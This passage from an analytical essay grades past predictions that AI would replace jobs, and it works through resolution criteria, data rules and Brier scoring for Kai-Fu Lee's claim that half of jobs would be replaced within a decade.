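| 2025 report | 22% | 47% | 30% |

By 2023 the machines' share had risen by one percentage point, while the forecast implied a rise of about eight. The final grade is harder because the forum's 2025 report added a third category, for tasks that people and machines share. If machines get half of the shared tasks, their share is 37 percent and the forecast missed by ten points. If they get all of them, their share is 52 percent and the forecast succeeded. The even split fits the earlier surveys much better, so "false" is the fairer verdict. All of these figures are estimates by executives, who know only roughly what share of tasks machines perform in their companies.

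The forum named the roles it expected to become redundant, so its prediction can be tested by occupation. The list included data entry clerks, secretaries, bookkeepers, accountants, factory workers and administrative managers. Levanon's American figures support the prediction for clerks, whose numbers have been falling relative to other jobs since 2023, but he found that secretaries had held up. A full grade would need counts for all 26 economies. On the American evidence, the list was partly right, and most of what it got right was already visible in 2018, when the forum published nearly the same list.

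### Why the verdicts agree or differ

| Prediction | By tasks | By occupations | By employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | False by 2021; undecidable by 2026 | The advice was wrong: radiologists increased | No sign of jobs lost |
| Amodei, 2025 | False for code in general; probably false at Anthropic by the deadline | No claim | No claim |
| Gartner, 2014 | Depends on the cut-off | Undecidable | False |
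| World Economic Forum, 2020 | False for the share of tasks | Partly right | Undecidable |

Hinton's prediction was the easiest to check against what happened to workers because he named one occupation with a licence and a professional register. Gartner referred only to "jobs", so a grader had no particular occupation to compare with others. Its prediction could still fail on employment, because even crude national totals rule out a claim as large as a third of all jobs. A grader could not have judged a forecast of 3 percent from the same figures.

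All four predictions had dates, but three are still partly undecidable. Dates helped when somebody was measuring the right thing at about the right time, as the forum was with its tasks. Amodei's window was a few months long, but Redwood gave its verdict one month after it closed and Fortune four months after. AI's share of code was rising quickly, so a grader has to estimate the share during the window from their later findings.

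Numbers could mislead in the same way. The figure of 85 million displaced jobs looks like the most precise of the four claims, but it is the hardest to check because no agency counts jobs displaced by machines. The 90 percent claim gave a precise share without specifying the total. The forum's forecast of 47 percent of tasks was less solid because it relied on executives' impressions, but the forum had asked the same question before and could ask it again to check the forecast.

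The methods disagreed most because of mixing capability with adoption. "Do better than radiologists" is a claim about what software can do, so a growing number of radiologists cannot make it false. A successful demonstration is likewise not enough to make "AI is writing" or "will be converted" true, because both describe what employers have done. Hinton's critics usually cite the employment figures, which show that his advice was wrong but don't settle his forecast about reading scans. His defenders cite the models that beat radiologists at finding pneumonia, but those models would not have helped a student who followed his advice in 2016 and chose another specialty.

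## Resolution criteria for "half of jobs replaced within a decade", worked through

Kai-Fu Lee's claim that AI would replace half of human jobs comes due in November 2027. A grader who starts now can write the rules before the last year's figures exist, although the earlier years already show how most of the grades will probably come out. The work takes seven steps:

1. Copy the claim in its original wording and fix the start date and the deadline.
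2. List the readings that a reasonable listener could give it.
3. Choose an event, a data source, a territory, a threshold and an undecided band for each reading.
4. Write rules for missing data, revised data and changes in the official list of occupations.
5. Ask several people to weight the readings, and to estimate the probability the speaker meant, without showing them any outcomes.
6. Publish the results of the first five steps, then look up the outcomes and grade each reading separately.
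7. Compute the scores and show how much they depend on the weights.

### The sentence and its dates

Lee told CNBC in 2017 that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs". Although Ma writes that Lee added the ten-year window later, radio station KFI AM 640's write-up of a CNBC interview, *The Machines Will Take Nearly 50% Our Jobs Over Next Ten Years*, already included it on 1 May 2017. On that evidence, the window closes in spring 2027. According to Futurism, Lee repeated the forecast on CNBC on 13 November 2017, which moves the deadline to November 2027.

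The later date is better because it is an exact day and gives Lee about six more months. The 2017 average can serve as the baseline for either date. Lee's 2019 version, 40 percent in 15 or 25 years, is a separate and milder forecast, so it should get its own grade.

### What each reading requires

Lee's sentence has at least five readings. For each one, the grader works out a percentage and compares it with a threshold.

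| Reading | Percentage to work out | Main source | Undecided band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could do half of jobs | Share of 2017 jobs in which machines can do the tasks that fill 80% of the hours, as cheaply and reliably as the worker | Tests on the tasks O*NET listed in 2017 | 35–55% |
| Machines have taken over half of jobs | Share of 2017 jobs whose work AI now does | Economists' estimates from payroll records | 35–55% |
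| Half of jobs were in occupations that shrank sharply | Share of 2017 jobs in occupations that have since lost at least a quarter of their workers | The employer survey of occupations | 40–50% |
| Employment fell by half | Fall in total employment since 2017 | Bureau of Labor Statistics; International Labour Organization (ILO) | 43–47% |
| Machines do half of work tasks | Share of the tasks people did in 2017 that machines now do | World Economic Forum employer surveys | 35–55% |

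The threshold is 45 percent in every row, because people use "half" as a round number in speech and KFI AM 640 reported Lee as saying "nearly 50 percent". The undecided band covers results that measurement error could push across the threshold. It is narrow for total employment, which statisticians measure well, and wide for anything that depends on judging what a machine can do. A reading is true if the result is above the band and false if the result is below it.

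The first row takes its rule on cost and reliability from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company staff and forecasters. The survey counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as inexpensively and as reliably as people do today. The threshold of 80 percent of hours is a compromise. A 100 percent threshold would exclude a job if a person still did one odd task, and a 50 percent threshold would count a job as replaced even if a person still did half the work.

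The fifth row counts only tasks that people did in 2017, so Lee gets no credit for work machines had already taken over.

Lee said "human jobs", which means the whole world, but only the United States has detailed enough records for most of the table. The grader can therefore use the American figures and check them against the ILO's world figures where those exist. This probably favours Lee, because workers in poor countries are less exposed to AI than workers in rich ones. If the claim fails in the United States, it is unlikely to have come true worldwide.

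### Rules for awkward data

Nobody counts the jobs that AI has taken over, so the second reading needs a rule for missing data. A lack of data doesn't make a claim false by itself. The grader collects the published estimates and uses the one most favorable to the forecaster. If even that estimate falls below the undecided band, the reading fails. If the estimates fall on both sides of the band, the reading is undecidable.

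Official figures also change after publication. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the Bureau of Labor Statistics' releases, the bureau cut its estimate of September's payroll gain from 60,000 to 3,000 in early December. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) next report* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, uses the figures as first reported and ignores revisions. That rule settles a question quickly and without dispute. For a ten-year claim, accuracy matters more than speed, so the grader should use the latest figures the bureau has published by the end of June 2028. The choice hardly affects Lee's claim, since September's revision of 57,000 jobs is less than a thousandth of 45 percent of American employment.

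The bureau adopted a new list of occupations in 2019, so its counts for 2017 and 2027 will use different categories. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has the same problem, and its rule is to map later figures back to the 2025 list with a crosswalk, a table that links old codes to new ones. The same method works with the 2017 list. Where officials split an occupation, the grader adds the pieces together, and where they merged two, the grader treats them as one in both years.

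The criteria also need a rule for wars and recessions. *How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, compares each job's employment with a projection. The question's writer promises to adjust the projections after a war and to exclude any job that suffers a shock unrelated to software, such as a safety ban on motor vehicles. These exceptions are sensible, but the writer decides when they apply.

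The rule for Lee can be simpler. The grader has to ask what caused a fall in employment only if the fall is large enough to reach the undecided band.

### Committing before looking

Splitting up the work limits the effect of hindsight on the criteria. One person, who has only the quotation and its date, lists the possible readings. Three others each divide 100 points among those readings and write down the probability they took "probably" to mean. Somebody else looks up the data after the group has published its choices.

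The group should also write down in advance what would make each reading true. On the total employment reading, the United States would need to have fewer than about 84 million jobs, down from 158.3 million in 2017. If the group cannot describe an outcome that would make the forecaster right, its criteria are impossible to meet.

Committing to criteria today still constrains the grading to some extent, because the last year of data is not yet complete. The bureau plans to publish the November 2027 payroll figures on 3 December 2027, and the occupational counts will come later.

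### The provisional grades

| Reading | United States | World | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could do half of jobs | AI completes 21% of freelance computer projects; robots are cheap enough for 0.3% of job tasks | No test | Open |
| Machines have taken over half of jobs | At most about 1.2%, in a large payroll sample | No estimate | On course to fail |
| Half of jobs were in occupations that shrank sharply | Total jobs rose 7.4% from 2017 to 2024, which leaves little room for this | No comparable count | On course to fail |
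| Employment fell by half | 158.3 million jobs in 2017, 170.0 million in 2024; 59.3% of adults in work in November 2026, about 60% in 2017 | About 3.6 billion people in work in 2026, and rising | On course to fail |
| Machines do half of work tasks | AI assisted about 4% of work hours in late 2024 | Machines have taken over 11 to 32% of tasks | On course to fail |

#### Employment

Lee's claim fails most clearly on total employment. The country had 11.7 million more jobs in 2024 than in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For employment to fall below 84 million by November 2027, the country would have to lose about 86 million jobs in a year, nearly four times as many as employers cut in the spring of 2020.

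Employment could not plausibly have grown enough without AI to make Lee right. For 170 million jobs to be even 43 percent below the number there would have been without AI, that number would have to be 298 million, which is more than the number of Americans aged 16 and over.

World employment does not appear to have halved either. Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports the ILO's projection that 186 million people, or 4.9 percent of the labour force, will be unemployed in 2026, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. If employment had halved since 2017, about 7.2 billion people would have had jobs that year, nearly the entire world population of about 7.6 billion.

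The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) projects that employment will grow by 3.1 percent this year in low-income countries and shrink by 0.1 percent in high-income ones, which it attributes to ageing populations. A grader checking a milder claim, such as a 2 percent loss, could easily mistake this decline for an effect of automation.

#### Occupations

The bureau's latest tables give counts for 2024 and projections for 2034 but no occupational counts for 2017, so the full calculation has to wait. Arithmetic settles most of it anyway. Suppose that 40 percent of 2017's jobs, the bottom of the undecided band, were in occupations that had lost a quarter of their workers by 2024. Total employment grew by 7.4 percent in those years, so the other occupations would have had to grow by

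(1.074 − 0.40 × 0.75) ÷ 0.60 − 1 = 29 percent

in seven years. All jobs together grew by 13 percent in the ten years to 2024.

The bureau expects office and administrative support to shrink more than any other group of occupations by 2034. The group had 19.3 million jobs in 2024. Even if every occupation in it had shrunk by a quarter since 2017, the group would have held only 16 percent of all jobs in 2017. Occupations also seldom collapse quickly. A forecaster quoted by Metaculus points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete.

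#### Jobs and tasks that machines have taken over

The 1.2 percent is an upper limit on net losses, since it assumes AI caused the entire shortfall in young workers' jobs in the ADP payroll study. Gross displacement, before any offsetting gains, could be several times larger, but it would have to be nearly thirty times larger to reach the bottom of the undecided band.

The grade for tasks is less secure. Executives told the World Economic Forum in 2018 that machines did 29 percent of the work. In its 2025 figures, the share is 37 percent if machines get credit for half of the tasks they share with people. By that count, machines have taken over (37 − 29) ÷ 71, or 11 percent, of the work people did in 2018. If machines get credit for all the shared tasks, they have taken over 32 percent, which narrowly misses the band. The surveys also count every kind of machine, while Lee spoke of AI.

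#### Capability

Only the capability reading could still change before the deadline. Under the strict rule, it looks unlikely to come true. Robots are cost-competitive on so few tasks that desk jobs would have to supply nearly all of the 45 percent, and clients would accept AI's work on only about a fifth of freelance computer projects. Without the requirements on cost and reliability, it looks much more likely, since GPT-5.5 matched experts on 85 percent of well-specified office tasks and robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks under favourable conditions.

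Scores on the freelance projects are rising fast, but nobody has run the test in the table, which would cover whole jobs. The right grade for the prediction is "open" until somebody does.

### A score for "probably"

The weights should come from Lee's wording. KFI AM 640 quotes him calling AI "the decision engine that will replace people", which suggests machines taking over jobs, so that reading might get 0.40. The capability reading gets 0.30, because he later used the word "displaceable" and his book estimated what AI would be able to do. A fall in employment gets 0.15, because many viewers would have understood him to mean that. Tasks get 0.10 and occupations 0.05, because he mentioned neither in that sentence.

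Readers who take "probably" to mean 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 give an average Brier score of 0.10 for a reading that comes true and 0.53 for one that fails. Four of the five readings are on course to fail. If *w* is the weight on the capability reading and that reading comes true, the weighted score is

0.10 × *w* + 0.53 × (1 − *w*)

| Whose view the weights represent | Weight on capability | Score if that reading comes true | Score if it fails |
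|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's 2017 wording | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Lee's later explanations | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| The television audience | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

How the grader divides weight among the other four readings doesn't affect Lee's score, because all four have the same grade. Lee can beat the score of 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 0.5 only if the capability reading comes true and the grader gives it about two-thirds of the weight or more.

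The probability Lee meant by "probably" affects his score about as much as the weights do. When the capability reading has a weight of 0.30 and is the only one that came true, his Brier score is 0.27 if he meant 0.55 and 0.57 if he meant 0.9.

The readings describe different events, so the grader should publish a score for each one alongside the weighted average. The average is useful only for showing how much the verdict depends on how the prediction is interpreted.

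### The 47 percent estimate under the same rules

The same steps apply to Frey and Osborne's estimate, with a start date of September 2013, a deadline of September 2033, and the jobs of 2010 as the baseline. The threshold can be exactly 47 percent because they calculated that figure instead of giving a round number.

For Frey and Osborne, the weights change far more than the dates. They wrote that they were not forecasting employment, so the employment reading gets zero weight, and the 20 percent rise in American employment since 2010 doesn't count against them. The capability reading might get 0.8. The remaining 0.2 goes to the claim that machines would take over most jobs in transport, office support and production "relatively soon", which is behind schedule but not yet due. The capability reading is still unresolved, as it is for Lee, with almost seven years left.

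In 2033, a grader can compute a Brier score for each of the study's 702 occupations and weight it by the number of jobs in that occupation in 2010. The study's 0.99 probability for telemarketers will score 0.0001 if machines can do the whole job and 0.98 if they cannot.

### How forecasters word these questions now

People who write forecasting questions about AI and jobs now mostly ask about a published number instead of asking whether machines will "replace" anyone. They use other methods to look for the effect of AI.

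Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) asks by what percentage American employment will differ from its 2025 level in 2027, 2030 and 2035. It asks the same about particular occupations, such as nurses, designers and software developers. To find out how much of the expected change comes from AI, it repeats the employment question with conditions attached. On 5 December 2026 the median forecasts were:

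| Change in US employment since 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| If the economy grows | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| If AI stops improving on benchmarks | +0.9% | +0.7% |

The gap between the first and last rows in 2035 is about 3 percentage points, roughly the reduction these forecasters expect further AI progress to cause. The number of people who answered each 2035 question ranged from 41 to 61, so part of the gap may reflect who answered. The design is still good because it makes forecasters state a counterfactual baseline. The forecast for 2027 is no change, and half of the aggregate forecast lies between −2.3 and +1.8 percent.

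To support its view that AI drives the expected decline, Metaculus also cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of 3 percent growth, which it treats as a baseline with little or no AI. That comparison is weaker because the bureau's projections already include some effects of AI.

#### A question about half of all jobs

The closest match to Lee's claim is Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* A date would have counted as "yes" if, by then, "the broader unemployment rate (U-6)" had reached 50 percent or higher, or the share of adults working or looking for work had fallen by at least half, from 62.5 percent to 31.3 percent or lower. U-6 counts the unemployed, people who have given up looking for work, and part-timers who want full-time jobs.

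Both conditions use official figures, but they can miss the event they are meant to detect. Suppose the share of adults in the labour force fell to 45 percent and 34 percent of those people were unemployed. Then about 30 percent of adults (45 × 0.66) would have jobs, half of today's share. The labour force share would still be far above 31.3 percent, and U-6 might be below 50 percent. Neither condition requires AI to be the cause, so a depression could also have settled the question.

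An earlier copy, Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, set the second limit at 46.9 percent, a fall of a quarter instead of a half. Someone later corrected the limit, and the question eventually closed without an answer.

Measuring the share of adults who have jobs avoids the gap between the two conditions, because that share falls whether people become unemployed or stop looking for work. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) uses this measure, and its 32 forecasters gave the event a 1 percent chance. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (2024) covers a much smaller fall by an earlier deadline, and 106 forecasters put it at 0.2 percent. A grader could use the 30 percent question for Lee's employment reading by changing only the deadline.

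#### Panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first results, from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. One question asks what share of American work hours generative AI will assist. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future version of a study linked to the St. Louis Fed, or from "a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel". This fallback is better than those in most forecasting questions because it specifies who will choose the substitute.

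The median expert expected 8 percent of hours in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. The survey had given the experts a starting figure of 2 percent, from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The 2030 forecast is therefore nine times the early figure but a little over four times the later midpoint, and some experts might have answered differently had they seen the later version. Question writers should say which version of a source counts for the baseline as well as for the outcome.

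The panel separates AI's progress from its effect on jobs. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030. Karger and colleagues went further and asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, telling respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, economists expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62 percent, and attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

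These forecasts could be badly wrong, but they show that well-informed people can accept the capability reading of Lee's claim and reject the employment reading. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. A grader who combined both readings into one question would not know which one people disputed.

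### Choices a critic could dispute

The choice of deadline, threshold and figures hardly affects Lee's grade. Four readings would still be on course to fail with a spring 2027 deadline, a 50 percent threshold, and either the first or the revised figures.

The definition of capability matters much more. An engineer might object that a machine able to do a roofer's work can do it even if it costs more than the roofer, and that the cost rule makes a question about technology depend partly on adoption. Without that rule, the capability reading might come true. The table includes the rule because Lee said "replace", and few employers replace a worker with a machine that costs more. This is the table's most debatable choice, so a grader should publish the result with and without the rule.

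Using the United States to judge a claim about the world is also open to objection. Lee invests in China, where companies may have automated faster than American ones, and the ILO's totals would not show this if displaced workers found other jobs. A critic with estimates for China would have a good case for adding a column for it.

Lee could fairly ask the grader to drop the employment reading, since in his book he expected fewer job losses than AI would make possible. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights raises the weight on the capability reading from 0.30 to 0.35. If the capability reading comes true, his score improves from 0.40 to 0.38.
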